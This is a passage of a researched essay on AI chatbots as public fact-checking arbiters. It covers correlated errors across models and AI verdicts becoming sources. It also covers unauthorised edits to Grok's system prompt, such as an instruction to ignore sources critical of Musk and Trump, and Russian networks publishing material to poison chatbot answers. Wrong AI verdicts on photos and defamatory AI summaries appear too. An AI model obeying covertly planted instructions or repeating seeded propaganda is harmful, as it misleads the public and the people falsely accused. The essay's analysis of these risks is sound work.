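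A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but someone who sees only the votes cannot tell which model to believe.

These studies tested forecasting, exam questions and comparisons of answers. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, measured shared errors in fact-checking. They gave several models the same prepared evidence on 300 claims. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma model were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Their errors overlapped more than those of two Qwen models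 of different sizes, so choosing models from different companies did not ensure different errors.

Many of these errors were unnecessary abstentions. Of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's 141 wrong verdicts, 113 were that there was not enough information, when the fact-checkers had reached a different conclusion. If every arbiter abstains on the same claim, people don't get the help they wanted, but they haven't been told that something false is true.

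Developers could try to choose systems whose errors differ. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. But combining different models helps only if the added models are accurate enough. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six stronger ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each did better alone. Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number measures independent information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

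### Evidence that errors are still partly scattered

AI systems disagree more about real claims than the studies of shared errors might suggest. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts on X that both rated. For 13.6% of the posts both rated, one bot's rating was "true" and the other's was "false".

Under the model from the section on accuracy, in which every post has one right label out of three, the February figures for agreement with fact-checkers imply that Grok was right about 65% of the time and Perplexity about 69%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 50% of posts. The observed agreement is barely higher, which suggests that the bots did not share most of their errors. This is only a rough estimate, because the accuracy figures come from 100 posts and the posts that both bots rated may have been unusually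 difficult. Still, it is some of the best evidence that errors are scattered, because it comes from the bots and posts that people actually used.

Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks* found similar variety among newer models. Lenz runs a fact-checking platform, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots disagree. It asked five leading models with web search to rate 997 claims from its users on a five-point scale from "True" to "False". All five agreed on only 37% of them. GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, which had strongly correlated errors in the study by Hossain and colleagues, gave the same verdict on 64%.

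The two results are compatible because models can disagree about how true a claim is and still share serious mistakes. On 40% of Lenz's claims, the verdicts differed by only one step, such as "True" and "Mostly True". On 3%, one model's verdict was "True" and another's was "False". Lenz did not have the correct answers to check the verdicts against, so a unanimous verdict in its data could be a shared mistake.

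At least one false story has misled several AI systems at once. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a rumour spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated the claim as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X also rated it true. Someone who checked one of these two bots against the other would have become more confident in the false claim.

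Even a single system doesn't always give everyone the same answer. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reported that Grok gave conflicting verdicts on the same content about the war. Pavlíček and colleagues had a smaller Qwen model judge each claim five times, changing only the order of the evidence. All five verdicts agreed on 200 of the 300 claims. Inconsistency is usually a fault in an arbiter, but it means that many people who ask the same question may not all get the same wrong answer.

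### Whether people absorb the same errors

An arbiter's mistake becomes the public's mistake only if people also accept it. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes. Once Spiro accounted for that, the models' apparent influence was small and not statistically significant. For every ten points of difference between a model's forecast and the community's earlier one, the community moved about 0.2 points towards the model.

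This finding is reassuring but weak. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. It also compared the last forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for only a couple of months. The predictions it used came from models released later.

Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy a chatbot, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than the models'. Spiro notes that Metaculus summarises forecasts with a weighted median, which would barely move if a few people copied an AI system. People who ask Grok about a rumour are often less knowledgeable than these forecasters, and the experiments on belief show that wrong verdicts influence readers like them.

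Before ChatGPT's release, the community tended to overestimate and underestimate probabilities on much the same topics as the models. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, relying on AI may reinforce old mistakes more than it creates new ones. But the comparison covers only five topics, and it too falls just short of statistical significance.

Small audiences are a stronger reason to doubt that the public shares Grok's errors. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the typical reply had only a few dozen views. Most users had asked Grok just once, and only 1.5% had asked five or more times. People typically asked for verification about six hours after someone had posted the claim, when many readers had already seen it without a verdict. About half of all requests were in languages other than English, which also divides the audience.

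These data come from Grok's first months in X's threads, and habits may have changed since. View counts for single replies also understate how many people receive a verdict on the same claim, because the sample had roughly two requests for each post that people asked about, and it included only some of Grok's replies. If Grok makes the same mistake each time, each reply shows it to another small group of readers.

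AI summaries in search are closer to a single arbiter than Grok is. Google's AI Overviews have billions of users, many of whom ask about the same news on the same day. Evidence about Grok's small audiences does not show that each error in these summaries reaches only a few people.

### Whether shared errors are easier to notice and fix

Defenders can reply that a shared error is easier to catch. If a million people see the same wrong answer and each has a one in 100,000 chance of noticing and reporting it, at least one report is almost certain. A company can then correct the answer for everybody. If 50,000 people instead make 50,000 different mistakes, someone has to find and correct each one separately. This advantage of a shared arbiter can reduce the total harm when mistakes do little damage before they are corrected.

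But the chance that a reader notices an error depends on having another source of information. If most people stopped looking elsewhere and that chance fell to one in ten million, the chance of even one report from a million readers would be less than 10%. Some outside checks may already be weakening, since Renault and colleagues reported that users proposed substantially fewer Community Notes after Grok arrived. A shared arbiter also gives anyone who wants to mislead the public a single system to influence.

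Using one AI system to check another won't reliably reveal an error that both make. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating one model's answers as correct and using them to grade other models. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Companies that use AI to monitor their systems therefore need to compare the monitor's judgements with some human judgements or other trusted answers.

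Noticing an error also doesn't guarantee that every system will stop making it. Full Fact published an article explaining that AI-made images of Earth weren't real, then asked chatbots about the images again. Grok and one of Google's Gemini models now used the article to answer correctly, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong.

### When AI verdicts become sources

AI systems that search the web can find verdicts written by other AI systems. If one system repeats another's mistake, a reader may take their agreement as independent confirmation. Journalists have long faced this problem when several news outlets rely on the same unnamed source.

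There is direct evidence that an arbiter's models can cite its own published verdicts, though this has been rare so far. Lenz set the search tools of four of its five models to exclude its own website, but the fifth had no such setting. The website still appeared among the sources in 39 of 5,000 answers. In ten of those, the model cited Lenz's published verdict on the claim it was judging.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose two systems are each right 90% of the time, and the second copies the first on a share *c* of claims and otherwise judges independently. The chance that both are wrong is

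0.1 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1)

With no copying, both systems are wrong on 1% of claims. If the second system copied the first at Lenz's rate, ten in 5,000 claims, the figure would still be about 1.0%. If it copied on 30% of claims, both would be wrong on 3.7%. Lenz's rate is not a good estimate of how common copying is in general. Blocking the website must have lowered the rate, but the claims came from Lenz's own users, so Lenz's verdicts on them were unusually easy to find.

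Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok, could make circular sourcing more common. Grok also fact-checks the articles, according to a notice on them. Readers can suggest changes, but when PolitiFact (2025) examined the site, readers could not see what edits had been made, and it was unclear how xAI handled errors. In Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia and the risks of invented knowledge*, researcher Taha Yasseri warned that citing sources like Grokipedia may reinforce existing biases and errors, especially because people easily mistake fluent writing for reliable writing.

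Corrections to such a source can be slow. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes finding errors in Grokipedia's entry about her, including a false statement that she and her colleagues had been involved in Twitter's moderation of a story about Hunter Biden's laptop. She reported the errors to the chatbot, which took about two weeks to fix them. Any system that had already used the entry could keep repeating the errors after the entry was corrected.

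AI verdicts can also become the standard for judging later systems. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) warns of "lock-in", in which people reuse a model's interpretation until it crowds out the alternatives. One of its examples is using model outputs as the correct answers in datasets that test other models. If such an answer is wrong, a new model loses points for getting the question right, and developers who train for a higher score will teach it the old mistake.

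## Who can tilt the arbiter

A shared error does the most harm when somebody chooses it. Accidental errors affect trivial and important claims alike, but a person who wants to mislead the public will pick the important ones. The chosen errors also lean in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

Suppose an arbiter judges 1,000 claims. Ten of them concern matters such as an election result, and a wrong verdict on one of these costs $1,000. A wrong verdict on any of the other 990 costs $1. If the arbiter errs at random on 1% of claims, the expected harm is

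0.01 × (10 × $1,000 + 990 × $1) ≈ $110

Someone who can falsify ten verdicts will choose the ten important ones, causing $10,000 of harm. The arbiter's accuracy is 99% in both cases, but the harm is about 91 times greater when someone chooses the errors.

The company that runs an arbiter can tilt it by changing its instructions or its training. Outsiders can try to tilt it by publishing false material for it to find.

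### Changes made inside the company

A chatbot's developer gives it instructions, called a system prompt, that apply to every conversation. Adding one sentence to the prompt can immediately change the answers all users get. This happened to Grok several times in 2025.

On 23 February, X users noticed that Grok's instructions for handling search results included "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Musk owns xAI, Grok's developer. According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. Users could find the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt. It is unclear how long the instruction had been in force when they noticed it.

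The second change was much easier to notice. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) described how Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours on 14 May. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers. The next evening, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder (2025) also reported answers in which Grok questioned the historical consensus on the death toll of the Holocaust, which xAI later blamed on the same change.

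After this episode, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could review every change, according to IT-Online. But if the company's explanations are right, twice in three months somebody inside xAI changed without approval how Grok treated a political subject across X, and an owner's good intentions would not have prevented either change.

In July xAI changed Grok's instructions again, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). An update meant to make Grok less politically correct led it to post extremist and antisemitic material. xAI rolled back the changes, apologised and deleted Grok's replies from that period. The American Prospect (2025) reported that experts were almost certain Musk was altering more than the visible prompt, perhaps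 by fine-tuning the model (training it further on selected examples or ratings). A published prompt would not reveal fine-tuning.

### False material for chatbots to find

Outsiders can't edit a chatbot's system prompt, but they can publish pages that it may draw on if it searches the web. The best-studied attempt to exploit this is a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda. Its roughly 150 sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly recycled from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

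Leaked documents suggest that at least one Russian contractor explicitly aims to influence chatbots. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, summarised a Bloomberg investigation of 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a firm under American, British and European sanctions. The agency planned reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence search engines and chatbots. It created at least three sites that resembled Wikipedia, but their hosting provider later blocked them.

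Plans for such campaigns don't show that the campaigns worked, and the people who run them have reason to exaggerate their success when they ask for money. Researchers have tried to measure success by asking chatbots about the false stories. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower rate a month later. The study put 13 questions to four chatbots, eight times each. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (about 8%) linked to Pravda sites, but only four of those used the links to support a false claim. About ten others presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a propaganda outlet more standing than it deserves.

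Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, asking obscure ones, and counting answers even when they had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own sample is also small. They repeated 13 questions, which does not show how chatbots would handle other questions.

Alyukov and colleagues also disputed the explanation. If the network had corrupted the models generally, its sites should have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions. But all 34 answers that linked to them were responses to narrow questions, 14 from NewsGuard and 20 written by the researchers. Questions about widely debunked claims produced no such links. They concluded that the main problem was data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, rather than successful manipulation.

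These explanations overlap. Every invented story starts in a data void because no reliable source has covered it yet. A propagandist who writes the only account of an invented event can mislead a chatbot without corrupting the model. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes create data voids on purpose.

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested chatbots on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. GDI, which studies disinformation, analysed 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of these answers. Some of the contested claims may be true, and GDI chose the subjects for their difficulty, so the 70% figure is closer to a worst case than a typical rate.

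The wording of a question also affects which sources a chatbot cites. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined 300 chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine and found that 18% cited sources linked to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

The think tank Demos tested five AI models with questions drawn from articles by a sanctioned organisation that poses as a human rights group. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of the answers presented the organisation's claims as legitimate or endorsed them. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning the sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model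 available only to developers.

| Audit | Questions about | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | Repeating a claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Claims from the same network | Supporting a claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | The war in Ukraine | Citing a state-linked source | 18% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned group | Treating a claim as legitimate or endorsing it | 16.6% |
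| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | Repeating a contested or false claim | 70–71% |

These figures don't form a trend, because the audits used different questions and counted different things. A chatbot can also cite a source without endorsing it. In NPR's July 2026 test, chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the state-backed stories that had already spread widely.

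NewsGuard's regular audits are more comparable with one another, though they cover false news claims of all kinds. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. But the rate was 20% in July 2025, according to *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), so most of the apparent one-year rise came in a single month. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28% for January 2026. That audit used ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeated every time would add ten percentage points. The series doesn't establish that chatbots have become easier or harder to mislead.

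Governments may influence AI models more through the press they control at home than through fake websites abroad. NPR described a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A model that learns a language largely from a controlled press can absorb the government's view even if no one intended to influence chatbots.

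Ordinary search has similar weaknesses. NPR found that AI answers and search results linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites at mostly similar rates. But a chatbot can turn such a site's content into a verdict, while a search engine shows the site as one link among several. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often when Claude failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded.

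### Whether competition keeps arbiters accurate

The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (2026) that commercial incentives push AI companies towards accuracy. He argues that Elon Musk can spread misinformation to devoted followers on social media without obvious damage to his reputation, but that an equally unreliable chatbot would lose users, because AI companies compete to build the most capable systems for a vast public with many political views.

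Williams also argues that a useful model has to be reliable across a huge range of subjects, which makes it technically hard to build one that also spreads conspiracy theories and quack science. The AI critic Gary Marcus says models tend to express similar, middle-of-the-road views because developers train them on more or less the same data, and the adjustments that would set one apart probably make it less accurate. But Marcus also warned that Musk had found another technique for shifting a model's views.

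Much of the evidence for Williams's view comes from Grok. *Elon's fact checker keeps checking him* reports that Grok declined to blame Democratic election victories on fraud, or air traffic control problems on diversity programmes, when The Washington Post tested it. A study Williams cites found that Grok labelled Republicans' posts as misinformation more often than Democrats'. These results would be surprising if Musk could easily make Grok share his opinions.

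The argument extends beyond Grok. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes a Financial Times column in which John Burn-Murdoch used survey data to argue that AI may counteract the populism and polarisation of social media. But Williams calls the broader thesis "highly speculative" and concedes that present conditions may not last. He also accepts that expert opinion is often biased and that converging on it could reduce the diversity of views.

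The episodes of May and July 2025 mostly support Williams. Grok's answers became so obviously bad that xAI reversed course, and in May it did so within hours. Losing customers could not have forced the decision that quickly, but the prospect of losing them may have. VentureBeat argued that Musk's attempts to politicise Grok were bad for business customers as well as ordinary users.

The February incident is a harder case for the argument. An answer that leaves out a source can look normal to a reader who has never seen that source. Users found the instruction by reading the prompt. If xAI had kept the prompt private, they would have had to infer the instruction from what Grok left out.

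Economists use the term credence goods for products whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them, such as some medical treatments and car repairs. Verdicts are often credence goods, because readers don't find out whether they were right, whereas a programmer soon learns whether a chatbot's code runs. Competition can therefore improve a chatbot's code without correcting its verdicts.

A simple model separates the size of the penalty from the chance of incurring it. Let *g* be what a company or its owner gains from a slanted verdict, *L* the loss if the public finds out, and *d* the probability that it does. Slanting the verdict pays when

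*g* > *dL*

Williams gives good reasons to think that *L* is large. But if discovery would cost a company $100 million and has a 1% chance, the expected cost is only $1 million, which an owner with strong political views might accept. The model also assumes that somebody weighs the costs, but an employee who changes a prompt without permission may not consider the company's losses.

Some customers want a slant. Tufekci observed in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown* that X users had long complained that Grok was "too woke" because it gave factual answers. When He and colleagues let people choose a chatbot, most liberals and most conservatives picked the one that leaned their way. Companies can also build an arbiter for one political audience. DiResta describes a Perplexity-powered AI answer engine inside Truth Social, Trump's social network. Such a product has less need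 to satisfy a politically diverse public.

A company that serves everyone can still be accurate in general but slanted on a few subjects. Williams considers Grokipedia "generally pretty reliable", while DiResta calls its entry on Musk hagiographic. Both judgements can be right. Readers would soon abandon an encyclopedia with thousands of wrong dates, but few would leave over one flattering biography.

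Grok's disagreements with Musk may not last. Sonnenfeld and Lipman tested five leading models in 2025 and found that all five, including Grok, debunked 20 false claims by Trump. They write that Musk retrained Grok a few days later.

### What quick discovery can prove

The public found the known changes to Grok quickly, or at least xAI reversed them quickly once the public had found them. This is evidence of resilience against crude changes. Millions of people use Grok in public, and they will notice if it answers a baseball question with a political monologue.

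The known cases can't show how often subtler changes go undetected, because they include only the changes someone found. Suppose a company's staff make three crude changes and 20 subtle ones, and the public finds all the crude ones within hours but only one of the subtle ones. The public record would contain four changes, and the other 19 would remain in force. These numbers are invented, but a record like xAI's would look much the same whether there were 19 hidden changes or none.

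Tests of overall accuracy are poorly suited to finding hidden slants. If a slant affects one verdict in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 verdicts has less than a 10% chance of including an affected one. A tester who suspects a slant on a particular subject has a far better chance of finding it by asking about that subject directly. Musk, Trump and the politics of South Africa were obvious subjects to try with Grok. A slant on an obscure regulation that affects the owner's business would be harder to guess.

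Some philosophers would object to an owner's power over an arbiter even if the owner never used it. On the republican view of freedom, which the Prindle Institute applies to Grok, people are unfree to the extent that their prospects depend on someone else's preferences. Users are less dependent on any one owner if they can switch to another chatbot, but they have no reason to switch if they can't detect a slant.

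## What wrong verdicts have led to, and whether they can be undone

The fifth premise of the low-stakes view is that errors can be undone. When Grok began posting about "white genocide" in May 2025, xAI stopped it within hours. That corrected Grok's later answers, but not the beliefs of anyone who had trusted an earlier one. Journalists and courts have recorded a few cases in enough detail to trace what wrong verdicts led to.

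### Real photographs judged to be old

On 9 June 2025 the San Francisco Chronicle published photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors during their deployment to Los Angeles. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two of them on X the same day and accused President Trump of neglecting the troops. One of the first replies included a screenshot of a ChatGPT answer that placed the soldiers at Kabul airport during the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan. The answer gave a title, a date and a military image archive as the source.

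Tuquero (2025) reported in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* that PolitiFact searched the archive and found neither photograph. Grok also linked the pictures to Afghanistan. X users accused Newsom of passing off old photographs, and one made a video repeating the accusation. Dirks, writing for NewsGuard, traced the claim to a single X post showing a ChatGPT answer.

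The user who had posted the screenshot then found the Chronicle's story and wrote that the pictures were clearly not from Afghanistan. PolitiFact published its correction on 10 June. The only harms anyone has shown are false beliefs and unfair accusations against a governor who was well able to answer them.

Grok made similar mistakes about photographs of hungry children in Gaza that summer. DW (2025) described two in *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids*. In replies to users, Grok identified a girl begging for food as a Yazidi girl in Iraq in 2014, but an Associated Press photographer had taken the picture in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. Under a post by Senator Bernie Sanders, Grok attributed pictures of a malnourished two-year-old and his mother to Yemen in 2016, but the pictures were from Gaza and about a week old.

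Many users repeated these verdicts, and some used them to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported. AAP, an Australian news agency, found that people had copied the answer about Yemen to Facebook and other platforms. In August, Grok misidentified a nine-year-old girl in a photo from Gaza as a Yemeni child photographed in 2018. People then accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photo, of spreading disinformation (Al-Monitor, 2025).

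One possible cause is the instruction for Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. A professor quoted in AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* suspected that the instruction had affected the answer about the girl, but X did not respond to questions.

These wrong rejections gave people a reason to dismiss evidence of a famine, which is more serious than a day's confusion about where soldiers slept. But nobody has shown that the rejections changed a vote, a donation or a delivery of food. Some of the people who repeated Grok's verdicts would probably have dismissed the photographs anyway.

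### Two wars in Iran

Grok made the opposite mistake during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. An AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly Tel Aviv's, got more than 6.8 million views. DFRLab found that users asked Grok about it 353 times and received 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes affirmed and denied the damage within the same minute, and some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

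Grok did better on a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said that it could not verify the claim. DFRLab counted Grok's mistakes but did not trace what readers did after seeing them. A false report that an airport has been destroyed could lead someone to abandon a journey or flee in the wrong direction, but the study shows no harm beyond possible false belief.

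Some evidence from the 2026 war is in Grok's favour. On 28 February a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 170 people, according to Iranian authorities. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, traced key footage to the school while other accounts placed it in Afghanistan or Pakistan. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* reports that Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February and 214 times on 1 March. By 8 April the total was 560, in 17 languages.

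ASL19, which runs Factnameh, also found that Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material, but ASL19 did not describe a particular failure or its consequences. It counted only replies that mentioned Factnameh, so its figures can't be used to calculate an error rate. They do show that a chatbot can relay a sound fact-check hundreds of times when people most need one.

The same strike also shows the harm a wrong rejection could do. Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, and some Iranian opposition accounts called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that it was real. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that such accusations succeed if they create "an interval of doubt", because disbelief has already spread by the time the correction arrives. People made this accusation, and Alimardani and Rigot do not report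 that any AI system misjudged the photograph, so the case is evidence only about the damage a wrong "fake" verdict from an AI system might do.

### False statements about people and companies

The clearest material harm comes from search summaries. A summary that says someone has a criminal record serves as a verdict, even if the user who looked up the name wasn't asking for a fact-check.

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was due to play a concert for the Sipekne'katik First Nation on 19 December 2025. Google's AI Overview included false claims that he had convictions for sexual offences and was on the national sex offender registry. According to mxdwn, a music news site, MacIsaac says in his lawsuit that the First Nation cancelled the concert after members of the public complained and cited the AI Overview. The First Nation later apologised and attributed the decision to incorrect AI-assisted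 information. MacIsaac has said that the claims came from articles about another man with the same surname.

MacIsaac told the Canadian Press, in a report carried by CKOM, that he feared for his safety the next time he went on stage. He sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026. No court has tested his claims, and the organiser had a motive to blame the software for its own failure to check. Still, the public apology is unusually direct evidence that someone acted on a wrong AI verdict. The summary could cause harm even with a small audience, because one of the people who believed it controlled the booking.

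Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges a larger loss. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, who had never sued it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million. These are allegations, and the amount a company demands is a poor measure of what it lost.

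PPC Land counted at least six AI defamation lawsuits in the United States over two years. That is few compared with the number of people who read AI answers, which supports the view that serious harm is rare, though lawsuits undercount it. When a customer reads a false summary about a company and chooses a competitor, the company has no reason to look for a cause.

### Verdicts that act without a reader

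A person who reads a wrong verdict can still doubt it. The formula for expected harm accounts for this with *b*, the share of readers whose belief changes. If software removes a post as soon as a system judges it false, the verdict takes effect whether or not anyone believes it, so *b* is effectively 1.

A case from Meta shows how far one mistake can spread, though it involved image-matching software rather than an LLM. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. A human reviewer later added the cartoon by mistake to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. Meta's software searches the platform for copies of the images in such banks. In January 2022, 16 months after the cartoon was posted, the software removed it, along with identical images posted by others.

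The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, found in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) that users had appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals, or 98%. Yet the cartoon stayed in the bank, where it could trigger more removals. The number of successful appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later the company had not acted on it. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank and reversed the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts only after the Board took up the case.

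Meta did not let the Board publish the total number of removals, so the 215 appeals give only a minimum. People who did not appeal had no way to know that other people's appeals were succeeding. To prevent such mistakes, two reviewers were already supposed to agree before an image entered this kind of bank. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes plans to use appeals to find wrongly banked images.

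An AI verdict would multiply in the same way if a platform stored it and applied it to every post making the same claim. Suppose a model rejects a true warning about a medicine, and the platform then shows 40,000 posts containing the warning to fewer people. The mistake becomes harder to find because fewer doctors and patients will see the posts and object. Showing posts to fewer people can hide an error better than removing them, because users may never suspect that anything happened to their posts, and so may not appeal.

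Some existing systems, such as Meta's note-matching software and X's AI note writer, depend on people's judgements before a note appears. A mistake by the software alone can therefore leave a post without a note, but it can't add one.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, face a similar choice about how to decide who won. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Kalshi has a staff member settle its markets. Polymarket relies on votes by holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who lose money if they vote with the losing side. A proposal in a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* would give the decision to an LLM and lock the model and its prompt into the contract when betting opens.

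Locking the prompt would stop an insider from quietly changing the judge, as one did with Grok, but it would also stop anyone from fixing a flaw found after people had placed their bets. If traders have $3 million at stake and the model gets the answer wrong, the whole sum goes to the wrong people at once, even if no trader believes the verdict. Markets can limit the damage by delaying payment while traders dispute the result, but this brings back the human judgement that the model was meant to replace.

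In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested three LLMs on 1,189 questions that markets had already settled. The best method, in which the models judged separately and more confident answers counted for more, was right 83.4% of the time and would have settled 197 markets wrongly. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some models switched from correct answers to wrong ones that others gave confidently. Two of the three models were small or already dated, so the best current models would probably do better. No money depended on the test, so any losses from these errors are hypothetical.

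### Noticing a mistake and changing the verdict

To undo the effect of a wrong verdict on belief, someone must notice the mistake, the operator must change the verdict, the people who saw it must learn of the change, and they must update their beliefs. The share of misled readers who end up corrected is the product of the success rates at each step. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, the share is

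0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

Mistakes about famous photographs are relatively easy to notice. Newsom's critics and supporters were both examining the pictures, and the Associated Press had dated records of the Gaza photographs. MacIsaac and Wolf River, by contrast, discovered the errors about them only through the harm those errors caused. The concert organiser confronted MacIsaac with the false summary, and Wolf River lost contracts.

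An AI system can change its verdict quickly when good evidence appears where the system looks. Grok began citing the Community Note on the fake airport video within about a minute of the earliest screenshot of the note, and used it 67 times to tell users that the video was not authentic. Grok still called the footage real in some later replies. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, reports that Grok gave the wrong city for a video of a driver hitting a man on a scooter, then gave the right one after a journalist replied with a police statement.

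A correction to one answer may not carry over to the next, because an LLM generates each answer anew and has no single stored sentence that an engineer could edit. The activist Robert Starbuck alleges that he complained to Google in December 2023 about false statements by its chatbot. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had submitted her resignation. Starbuck sent further notices in July and August 2025, and lists 22 false statements from the following two months, including invented accusations of rape.

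A Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The judge had to treat the allegations as true at this stage, so the decision doesn't establish them. But Google has not argued that the statements about Starbuck were accurate. Many of the later statements differed from the first ones. If the allegations are right, blocking one falsehood would not have stopped the system from producing another.

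Courts can order a company to stop repeating a wrong verdict, as a Munich court did in May 2026 after Google's AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams. The system had confused the publishers with other companies, and its claims did not appear in the search results it cited. Google argued that users know AI answers can be unreliable and can check the links. According to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), the court replied that the summaries were self-contained statements, so the chance to do more research did not excuse Google.

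The court also reasoned that if Google were not liable, the victims would have no remedy, because the websites had never made the claims. PPC Land reports that each violation of the order can bring a fine of up to €250,000. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) cites rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that also accept liability for AI-generated statements. The law isn't settled, because Germany's highest civil court has yet to hear an appeal in the Hamm case and Google plans to challenge the Munich order, according to *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026).

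An order like this one protects future readers, and damages compensate the victim, but neither corrects the beliefs of people who have already read the summary.

### Reaching the people who saw it

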